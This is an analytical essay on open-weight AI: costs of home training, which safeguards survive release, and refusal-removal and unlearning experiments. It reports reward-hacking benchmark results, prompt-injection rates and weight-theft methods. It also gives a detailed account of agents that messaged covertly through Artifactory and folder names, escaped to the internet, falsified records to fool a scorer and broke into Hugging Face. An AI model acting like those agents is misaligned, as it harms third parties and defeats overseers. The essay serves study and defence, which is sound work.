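Distillation is the most effective way to get around the cost of training. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. At a sixfold yearly gain, that saving of about thirtyfold equals ln(30) / ln(6) = 1.9 years of progress, which would shorten the household's wait from 5.1 years to 3.2. The waits at 16× and 60× would shorten by less, because those rates already include some distillation.

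A household can do a modest version of this now. Hosting services charge $1.20 per million tokens for Muse Glimmer, so a billion tokens of its output would cost $1,200. Training an existing 27-billion-parameter model on that output would take the gaming card about 19 days. But the household would be using one company's open model to train another's, so it would depend on both companies having released their weights.

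Developers can distill closed models too. In February 2026, Anthropic accused other AI companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and an accusation isn't proof. Even if it is right, those companies would have needed capable models of their own and enough compute to train them on Claude's answers. Distillation also wouldn't fully explain how Chinese developers keep up with American ones, as Epoch AI notes in its newsletter, citing Nathan Lambert's work on the subject.

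Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it would stall if nobody paid for frontier training. People who distil a model at home are unlikely to test whether it has inherited the stronger model's flaws, which gives developers another reason to fix those flaws in the original.

### Pooling home computers

Howard imagined volunteers training a model together on their gaming computers. If coordination wasted no computing power, 158,000 graphics cards could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a year. The hardware might be free, since the volunteers already own it, but they would have to pay for electricity. If each card drew 500 watts and power cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $100 million, as much as GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

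Slow home internet connections are a harder problem, because computers that train a model together have to keep exchanging their changes to the weights. For a model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 54 GB. A home connection that uploads 50 megabits a second would take 2.4 hours to send one set and 2.7 years to send 10,000. Volunteers could reduce this time by compressing the changes and sending them less often, but a data centre with fast links between its chips still has a large advantage.

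The newest designs may increase that advantage. Sanderson and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models work best at large scale, because the developer has to spread a huge number of weights over many well-connected chips. A full copy of a frontier model also won't fit on any volunteer's graphics card, so volunteers would have to split each copy between homes and exchange data even more often.

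Pooling hardware would change who could train a model more than what it cost. Thousands of strangers could jointly train a model too large for any one of them, and a government might find it hard to stop them. They would also struggle to keep the project secret, so a criminal group or rogue company that wanted to avoid attention would do better with its own small cluster. *The Closing Window* warns about this case, because falling compute requirements would let such clusters train dangerous models unnoticed long before a single gaming card could.

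### Efficiency and total spending

A 2025 article in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that AI companies will buy more chips as training becomes more efficient. Many commentators had expected them to buy fewer after DeepSeek showed how little compute it needed. Better methods make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same money produces a better model. They also make AI cheaper to use, so customers use more of it, especially where it can replace human work. Spending on compute for AI has risen more than a thousandfold even as efficiency has improved quickly.

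That history shows that efficiency doesn't have to reduce spending, but not that efficiency caused the increase, since investors may simply have become more optimistic about AI. In the article's example of a boom that ended, US spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, then shrank as a share even though computers kept improving. AI spending could shrink in the same way if most people soon have a model that is good enough for them. The author doesn't expect this, because an AI that could do most jobs would justify spending on the scale of total wages, which are about 60% of the US economy.

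If AI reaches a plateau, the access effect will continue after the performance effect has faded, and home training could eventually catch up, as step 2 predicts. If AI keeps improving, each gain in efficiency will make last year's models cheaper to train while giving the largest companies a reason to spend more on the next ones. People training at home would then have to compete with those companies for chips and memory, as buyers of gaming cards already do.

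## Which safeguards survive release, in experiments

Because people at home run and fine-tune models that somebody else pretrained, they inherit some of the developer's safety work along with the model. The rest stays on the developer's servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review the protections that developers use. The main ones divide up like this:

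| Protection | Where it is | What happens when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer's service | They stop working, because users no longer need the service |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate software around the model | Users can switch them off |
| Withdrawal and correction | The developer's control of every copy | The developer can publish a better version, but the old copies remain |
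| Trained refusals | The weights | They remain until someone retrains the model |
| Dangerous knowledge the model never learned | Missing from the weights | It stays missing until someone supplies it |
| Goals and habits | The weights | They go wherever the file goes, unless someone changes them |

Step 3 of the argument is right about monitoring, bans, filters and withdrawal. Losing the power to withdraw a model matters for alignment as well as for misuse. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released a few months later. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn those copies.

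Tracing is a partial exception. Some methods mark a model's output through the software that generates the text, and users can disable the marking. Developers can also train an identifying pattern into the weights. This is harder to remove, but developers have trouble making such patterns both durable and inconspicuous. A pattern could help an investigator identify the model someone used, but it wouldn't prevent the harm.

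### Refusals and unlearning

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues on why refusal training is so easy to undo. They explain that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may therefore still have everything it learned about the pathogen.

"Unlearning" methods aim to train a model until it can no longer produce dangerous knowledge. Researchers measure how well this lasts by counting the steps of further training it withstands. In each step, a program shows the model a batch of examples and slightly adjusts its weights.

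Safeguards have performed poorly in experiments. According to Casper and colleagues, current safety training and unlearning have consistently proved vulnerable to dozens of fine-tuning steps. The best methods withstand several hundred steps in independent tests. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but a defence that holds against the attacks they tried can fail against a different one. Methods that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

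Some researchers have tried teaching models false facts about dangerous procedures, so that anyone who bypasses the models' refusals gets useless instructions. O'Brien and colleagues had trouble making this work at scale.

A newer defence, PATCHER, shows both progress and how far there is to go. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how it works. The developer simulates harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model and records how far the weights move. If *θ* stands for the original weights and *δ* for that movement, the developer then trains the original to minimise

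*α* × *L*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(*θ*),

where *L* is lower the better the model is at giving safe answers, and *α* sets how much weight the simulated attack gets. The model learns to answer safely both as it is and after a shift like the one the attack caused. Simulating a long attack is expensive, so PATCHER uses each *δ* for many training steps before computing a new one.

The main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on one of three collections of harmful examples, then counted how often it complied with a standard set of harmful requests:

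| Harmful examples | Compliance after ordinary safety training | Compliance after PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | 56% | 18% |
| Second collection | 70% | 37% |
| Third collection | 76% | 71% |

The paper's abstract says PATCHER cut harmful compliance by 67.5% on this set of requests, but that figure is for the first collection. For the third, the cut was only 6%. An older defence, also designed to survive harmful fine-tuning, did worse than ordinary safety training, and models with it complied with 91% to 97% of the requests, depending on the collection. A developer who trusted the older method's published results could have released a less resistant model than one who used only ordinary safety training.

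### Knowledge the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their pretraining data. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and passed more than 90% of the documents because they contained too few. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This second stage used about 0.83% as much compute as training the main model. The strictest version skipped it and removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

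The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They had trained the unfiltered model until it got about half of the questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. The filtered models knew much less about this subject, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The best safeguards the team compared, which developers add after pretraining, withstood less than a tenth as much.

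The formula for training compute gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens. A gaming card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 34 hours, compared with more than seven years to pretrain the model from scratch. Filtering therefore makes tampering much more work, but still affordable. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They don't know whether finding suitable training text would be a bigger obstacle than compute.

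Filtering also didn't stop a model from answering questions when the researchers gave it documents containing the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking, an additional defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this. But none of the defences they tested held against someone who both supplied documents and retrained the model. Lacking this knowledge may still slow a model down, since human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical sources. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

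Casper and O'Brien led both the experiment and the review that recommends filtering, and the 10,000-step result comes from the team that built the models. The review itself says that defences usually look weaker when outsiders test them than when their inventors do. The team published the models, so outsiders can check the result. It is also unclear whether the result applies to frontier models, which learn more from each example and might pick up dangerous abilities from documents that look harmless. The review says that a version of filtering OpenAI's researchers tried with gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to say why filtering worked in the experiment but not in gpt-oss.

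Even if filtering works at scale, it works much better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove a whole field of science, but that it doesn't produce lasting changes in simpler tendencies, such as whether a model is abusive or refuses harmful requests. Honesty towards the user is also a tendency, so filtering probably can't protect against misalignment the way it protects against the misuse of virology. It may not suit hacking either, because defending a network takes much of the same knowledge as attacking one, and a model without that knowledge would be bad at both.

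### A worst-case test before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can remove its safeguards to find out how dangerous it would be if determined people did the same. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other models on tests of dangerous abilities.

The altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss may be slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but the researchers didn't think it substantially advanced the frontier. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because of these results.

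Adversarial fine-tuning before release is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses, because a hostile user would remove the refusals. Such tests are also rare, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported running them before release.

The comparison with other open models estimates marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but small additions accumulate. If each new open model were 5% more dangerous than the best one before it, every release would look like a minor change, but the tenth would be 63% more dangerous than the original model. The test also used the fine-tuning methods and tools of 2025, while people can keep their copies of gpt-oss and apply better methods and tools to them later.

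OpenAI's test was about misuse, so it leaves open the question of how the model behaves when nobody has tampered with it.

### How open models behave by default

The best recent evidence on that question comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good result instead of doing the task properly.

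Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the design. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a model had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. The results varied enormously:

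| Model | Weights | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

No open model came close to the best closed ones, but the two worst models were closed, and the best open model cheated less often than the worst Gemini 4 model. Keeping weights private evidently doesn't make a model behave well. Training probably matters more, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, from the same company.

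The figures are uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The scenarios also give models opportunities to cheat, so a score of 44% doesn't mean a model would cheat on 44% of the jobs people normally give it.

Open models did worse on another benchmark, which measures prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or other document for someone else's model to read and obey. iAfrica reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that came within about two months of the frontier on a general index of ability. If the attempts were independent, these rates would mean that about one attempt in six succeeded against Nemotron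 and about one in fifteen against Kimi.

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was also the easiest of 24 models to break in a public competition that Gray Swan held in November. Attempts to break it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break.

These comparisons may make closed models look slightly better than they are, because their developers can run filters behind the service, and an outside test can't always distinguish the filter's effect from the model's. Gray Swan is also not fully independent. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control, but it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories and developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia. Judging by Nemotron's results, the partnership doesn't seem to have biased the tests in Nvidia's favour.

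### What reaches a local user

When somebody lets an open model manage the email and files on their home computer, the developer won't notice if it deletes the wrong folder or obeys a stranger's hidden instructions. Users can install a filter, but many won't, so their protection depends largely on how the model behaves by default. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says people who host an open model themselves want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in".

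Alignment work done before release still affects this user, so it becomes more important as centralised safeguards weaken, which is the opposite of the conclusion in step 4.

Users can damage alignment without meaning to. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) describes a model that gave unsafe instructions in unrelated areas after researchers trained it to give insecure coding advice. Casper and colleagues say that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour, and that compressing a model, as people often do to fit it on a home computer, can also impair its safety. A small business that fine-tunes an open model on its own invoices could therefore make the model less trustworthy without realising it. Developers could reduce this danger by checking before release that a model's good behaviour lasts through ordinary fine-tuning and compression,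 which is an easier standard to meet than resisting deliberate tampering.

Casper and colleagues accept that hostile users can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so developers can only hope to make doing so sufficiently laborious. Suppose 100,000 people download a well-aligned model and 100 of them retrain it to do harm. The other 99,900 still have a model that rarely cheats them or obeys strangers. If harm grows with the number of bad copies, as with deleted files and stolen passwords, the developer's work has prevented a great deal of it. But if a single copy can cause a catastrophe, the 100 people matter far more than the rest, and the alignment they removed does nothing to stop them.

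## Leaks, thefts and misuse on record

Experiments can show how easily people could remove a model's safeguards, but it is harder to find out what people have done. A leak, theft or crime enters the public record only if somebody notices and reports it.

### Leaked and stolen weights

The two best-known leaks came from people who had permission to use the model. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models. An employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

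Both cases support antirez's point that one insider is enough. They are weaker evidence that frontier models will leak, because developers share those weights with far fewer outsiders.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American think tank RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker a company could probably keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. RAND thought companies would probably need government help to reach level 5.

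A stolen model wouldn't necessarily become widely available. A spy agency that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep it secret, so the developer would lose control of a copy without the public gaining access. A criminal gang might sell or publish the weights.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that thieves have a growing incentive to steal weights as frontier models become more powerful and expensive. They study attackers who try to smuggle weights out of a data centre. A thief who sent out 2 terabytes at only 10 megabits a second to avoid attention would need about 18 days. Compressing the file to a tenth of its size would cut that to less than two. The thief can also use a compression method that is very slow to reverse, since nobody has to run the model until it arrives.

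Even so, no frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not notice a careful thief or may not disclose the theft.

The closest case involves Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks in October 2026. In the first, a criminal group took billing information and customers' credentials. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. Inc. Russia and *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) both report that the company's November 9 statement listed model weights among the compromised data. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time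 in several weeks*, the first attack also exposed some partly built models.

None of these accounts identifies the models. Fireworks' business suggests they were customers' own versions of open models, which would be a serious loss for those customers but wouldn't put a new frontier model into circulation. Still, the case shows that weights can leak through a supplier, however well the company that trained the model protects its own computers.

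### Counting modified models

Nobody has to steal an open model, so the evidence on open models is about what people do with them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, says Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models (models altered to suppress refusals), up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000.

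One reason for the growth is Heretic, a free program that removes a model's refusals. Users type two lines of instructions, and the process can take a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that this used to be work for a senior employee at a leading laboratory. According to the law firm Akerman, Heretic's creator claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total.

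These figures are good evidence that removing refusals has become a hobby, as step 3 of the argument predicts. They say very little about harm, which depends on how people use the models:

added harm = users × share who attempt harm × added chance of success × damage per success

The number of models doesn't measure any of these quantities. One original model can have dozens of entries if people upload it in several sizes and compression levels, and some entries may have almost no users. The number of downloads is closer to the number of users, but one person can download twenty models, and automated systems download them too.

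Many users also have harmless or useful purposes. Gizmodo describes a startup called Abliteration that sells a modified version of GLM-5.3 to people who test computer security. Police can use such models to simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, and some of his users presumably agree.

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) offers more direct evidence about danger. Hadley directs a benchmark that tests whether models will help terrorists, and its pilot found almost no guardrails on abliterated models. That finding is about what the models will answer. The benchmark separately tries to measure "operational uplift", meaning whether an answer gives a terrorist something that a search engine wouldn't.

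### Misuse that somebody noticed

Many of the documented cases of misuse involve closed models, including those Anthropic disclosed in biology and in Iranian and Chinese operations. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, says Anthropic's latest quarterly misuse report found cybercriminals trying to use Claude in more than two dozen countries.

There are fewer known cases involving local models, and the evidence for them is weaker. In NPR's report, somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user asked for help getting past a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Researchers know about these people only because they discussed their activities online. The first case is an unverified claim and the second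 is advice, so neither shows that a modified model helped anybody commit a crime.

It would be a mistake to conclude that criminals prefer closed models. Developers can monitor closed models but not local copies, so the number of known cases depends on the chance of detection as well as the amount of misuse:

known cases = actual cases × chance of detection

Suppose people misuse closed models 1,000 times and local models 1,000 times. If developers detect 20% of the closed-model cases and outsiders learn about 0.5% of the local ones, the public record will contain 200 cases with closed models and 5 with local ones. Closed models would appear to be misused forty times as often, even though the true numbers were equal.

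The formula doesn't show that local misuse is widespread but undetected either. Assuming a detection rate of 0.5% turns five known cases into an estimated 1,000, but nobody has measured the rate. Sokhansanj found little direct evidence of misuse with local models, which is what one would expect whether it was rare or common.

Victims can't always identify the model behind an attack. When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that an AI system had broken into its network, it had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and still didn't know which model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that it was neither. If OpenAI hadn't come forward, people could easily have cited the attack as evidence against open weights.

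### Stealing access

Criminals also steal access to models, which security researchers call LLMjacking. According to LB.ua, Google's threat analysts have seen it increase significantly this year. They found sellers on underground markets offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account.

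Other attackers break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes a similar attempt, which the security company Symantec caught using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. A group sent the decoy a complete set of instructions telling the model to look for vulnerable computers, steal passwords and databases, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, although most only checked what was there or tried stolen keys.

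The Fireworks thieves may have had the same goal. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that Fireworks thinks they wanted to sell access to language models. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the security company Wiz groups the attack with several others on platforms for AI developers under the name "Black October", and says their purpose was to steal credentials.

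If a free model on an ordinary computer could do everything criminals wanted, they would have less reason to steal Claude subscriptions or other people's servers. The thefts therefore count against the strong form of step 2, because they suggest that frontier models and the hardware to run them are both still scarce enough to steal. They don't show how scarce, though, because criminals have other reasons to steal. Criminals have long hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency simply because somebody else pays the bill, and Symantec's researchers say that using a stranger's model also hides the attackers' identity and protects them from bans.

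Stolen access also weakens closed developers' safeguards, because a ban falls on the account's real owner while the thief moves on to another account. Bans still seem to cause trouble, since sellers offer free replacements. If attackers hijack a server that runs an open model, no developer can ban them. Sokhansanj's point that rented hardware leaves a trace is also less reassuring here, because the trace leads to the victim.

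### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The most serious misalignment incident on record involved closed models that nobody had stolen or modified. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 12, during training, an agent (a copy of a model that works on a task with software tools) couldn't get a file it needed. It left a note in Artifactory, the internal service from which agents installed software, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through Artifactory. By May 26, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

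OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the board again, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, the agents had made a new board by writing messages in folder names.

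They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must use a particular flaw in a program to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how this led to an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had got each flag. They organised large projects to fool the scorer, including ways to falsify records of their own actions, and the attack grew out of these projects. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000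 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Between July 10 and July 13, the agents found credentials exposed online for 14 Hugging Face users, combined them with previously unknown flaws in the company's software, and ran their own commands on 41 of its production workers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. None of this helped their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the method and the flags they already had would have been enough.

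Some agents recognised they were doing something wrong. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused, and then another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

The two investigations differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. In both accounts, the attack was a means of passing a test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

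METR's report is a valuable check on OpenAI's, but it was not fully independent. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The three also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### What a closed developer could and couldn't control

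The agents were misaligned even though the weights were private, and releasing the weights wouldn't have fixed that. The incident therefore contradicts the idea that alignment matters only while companies control access. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the agents reasoned at enormous length and ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have identified the attack as unsafe, but METR didn't check this claim.

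Because OpenAI controlled the models, it was able to stop the tests and quarantine the research model's weights once it understood what was happening, which it couldn't have done with a released model. But it didn't notice the suspicious activity until July 19, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. By then the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI has since tightened access to its model weights, which an intruder with administrator access might have tried to reach.

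Outsiders keep finding things that OpenAI missed or didn't disclose. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher found evidence that OpenAI's agents tested Hugging Face's defences on May 13, almost two months before the main attack. OpenAI had disclosed part of that day's activity, but apparently not all. It acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public.

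A household couldn't repeat an attack on this scale with its own hardware. An RTX 5090 has room for about six full-length conversations with Muse Glimmer, so running 700 at once would take 117 cards, costing nearly $600,000. Muse Glimmer is also much weaker than the models OpenAI was testing. But a company or a criminal gang could afford that many cards, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. Somebody who then gave a large group of agents an impossible task might have no security team monitoring the agents.

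Smaller incidents like this may already have happened on private computers. METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those developers keep extensive records and employ people to read them. Few people keep or review such records for an agent on a home computer, so the record of misalignment probably underrepresents local models, as the record of misuse does.

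### An open model in the investigation

Hugging Face's response to the attack is one of the best practical arguments for open weights. Its staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what the intruder had done, which meant giving the models many real attack commands. They first tried closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News. The safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

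The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware and used it to finish in hours work that would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems. Sending the logs to a hosting service would have exposed those credentials to another company, which could itself be breached. Fireworks, one such service, had breaches a few months later.

This supports the claim, made in the industry's open letter, that open models help defenders. It gives less support to the hope that widely available AI will keep misaligned AI in check, because GLM-5.2 helped people understand an attack that had already succeeded, and Hugging Face has far more hardware and expertise than most victims. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer could have done the same work, but nobody has tested that on this attack.

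Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers can reduce the problem by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for doing so. That helps defenders who apply in advance and are approved, but a small company that has just discovered an intruder may have time only for a model it can download.

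## Who releases weights, and what the rules say

Hugging Face could download GLM-5.2 during an emergency only because Z.ai had chosen to publish it. Step 1 of the argument is a prediction that the few developers who can afford to train such models will keep publishing them.

### Which developers publish their best models

Their policies at the end of 2026 were roughly as follows:

| Developer | Weights it publishes | Examples |
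|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Its best model | Kimi K3.1 Pro is open |
| DeepSeek | Its best model | DeepSeek V4 Pro is open |
| Z.ai | Its best model, after a delay | GLM-5.3 is open |
| Xiaomi | Its main models | The MiMo series is open |
| Alibaba | Many models, but not always the largest | Qwen3.8 27B is open, Qwen3-Max (2025) is closed |
| Mistral | Some of its largest models | Mistral Large 3 is open, Mistral Medium 3 is closed |
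| OpenAI | Smaller models | gpt-oss-120b is open, GPT-6.2 Astra is closed |
| Google | Smaller models | Gemma 4 31B is open, Gemini 4 Argon is closed |
| Meta | Smaller models | Muse Glimmer is open, Muse Spark is closed |
| xAI | Older models | Grok 2.5 is open, Grok 4.7 is closed |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Fable 5.2 is closed |

All five American companies in the table keep their best models closed, and most of the companies that publish theirs are Chinese. Without the Chinese releases, the best open model on the Progress Index would probably have been Amazon Ergo. Open models would then have been 177 days behind on December 3 instead of 93.

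Developers' release policies can also change quickly. In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time. Two years later it was selling access to Muse Spark and publishing only a smaller model distilled from it. If the Chinese developers did the same, people would still have the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but open models would start to fall further behind closed ones.

### Why developers publish or don't

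Free weights attract users. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. American companies like them because they are cheap and perform well enough. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate Chinese models' share of overall use, since a company that wants only OpenAI's models can buy them directly from OpenAI.

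Publishing weights also drives prices down. Suppose it costs $1 to generate a million tokens, and a developer has to charge $2 to recover its training costs. A hosting service that downloads the weights has no training costs, so it can charge $1.10. That may suit a developer who wants to take business from richer rivals, but it gives those rivals a good reason to keep their own weights private. Hedlin notes that some open developers have trouble raising money because investors doubt the economics of giving a model away.

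Governments can make up the difference. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party say China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also say state investment funds and subsidised computing power help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. The committees see a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They are hostile observers, but a government could want foreign users in order to create that dependence.

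A developer that releases weights to attract users has less reason to do so once it has them. The committees point out that some new Chinese licences already require big companies to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer. They also cite reports that the Chinese government has considered withholding the country's strongest models from foreign users. Doing so could reduce the supply of new open models more than any American law, because most of the best ones come from China.

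Closed developers also cite security, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this motive matters, because a company that thinks its model is too dangerous to publish also makes more money by keeping it closed. Hedlin wants the American government to change the incentives by promising to pay developers who publish frontier models that meet set standards for performance and safety. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also suggests that closed laboratories sell American open developers the right to distil their models.

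### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, reports that American officials might ban businesses from using Chinese open models started a public argument. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition that published an open letter on July 24. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by August 3. Amazon, Meta, Mistral and SpaceX signed, but Anthropic didn't.

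Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, Fireworks AI hosts them, and DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks. OpenAI, Google and Meta could support other people's right to publish without releasing their own best models. According to Fortune (2026), Greg Brockman of OpenAI told journalists the day before the letter came out that "having more models is a good thing".

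The letter's main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". The signatories add that closed models can also be breached and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They consider it risky to rely on a few such models, since each is a single point of failure. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". On distillation, they want the law to target unlawful copying of closed models without restricting a technique that most developers use.

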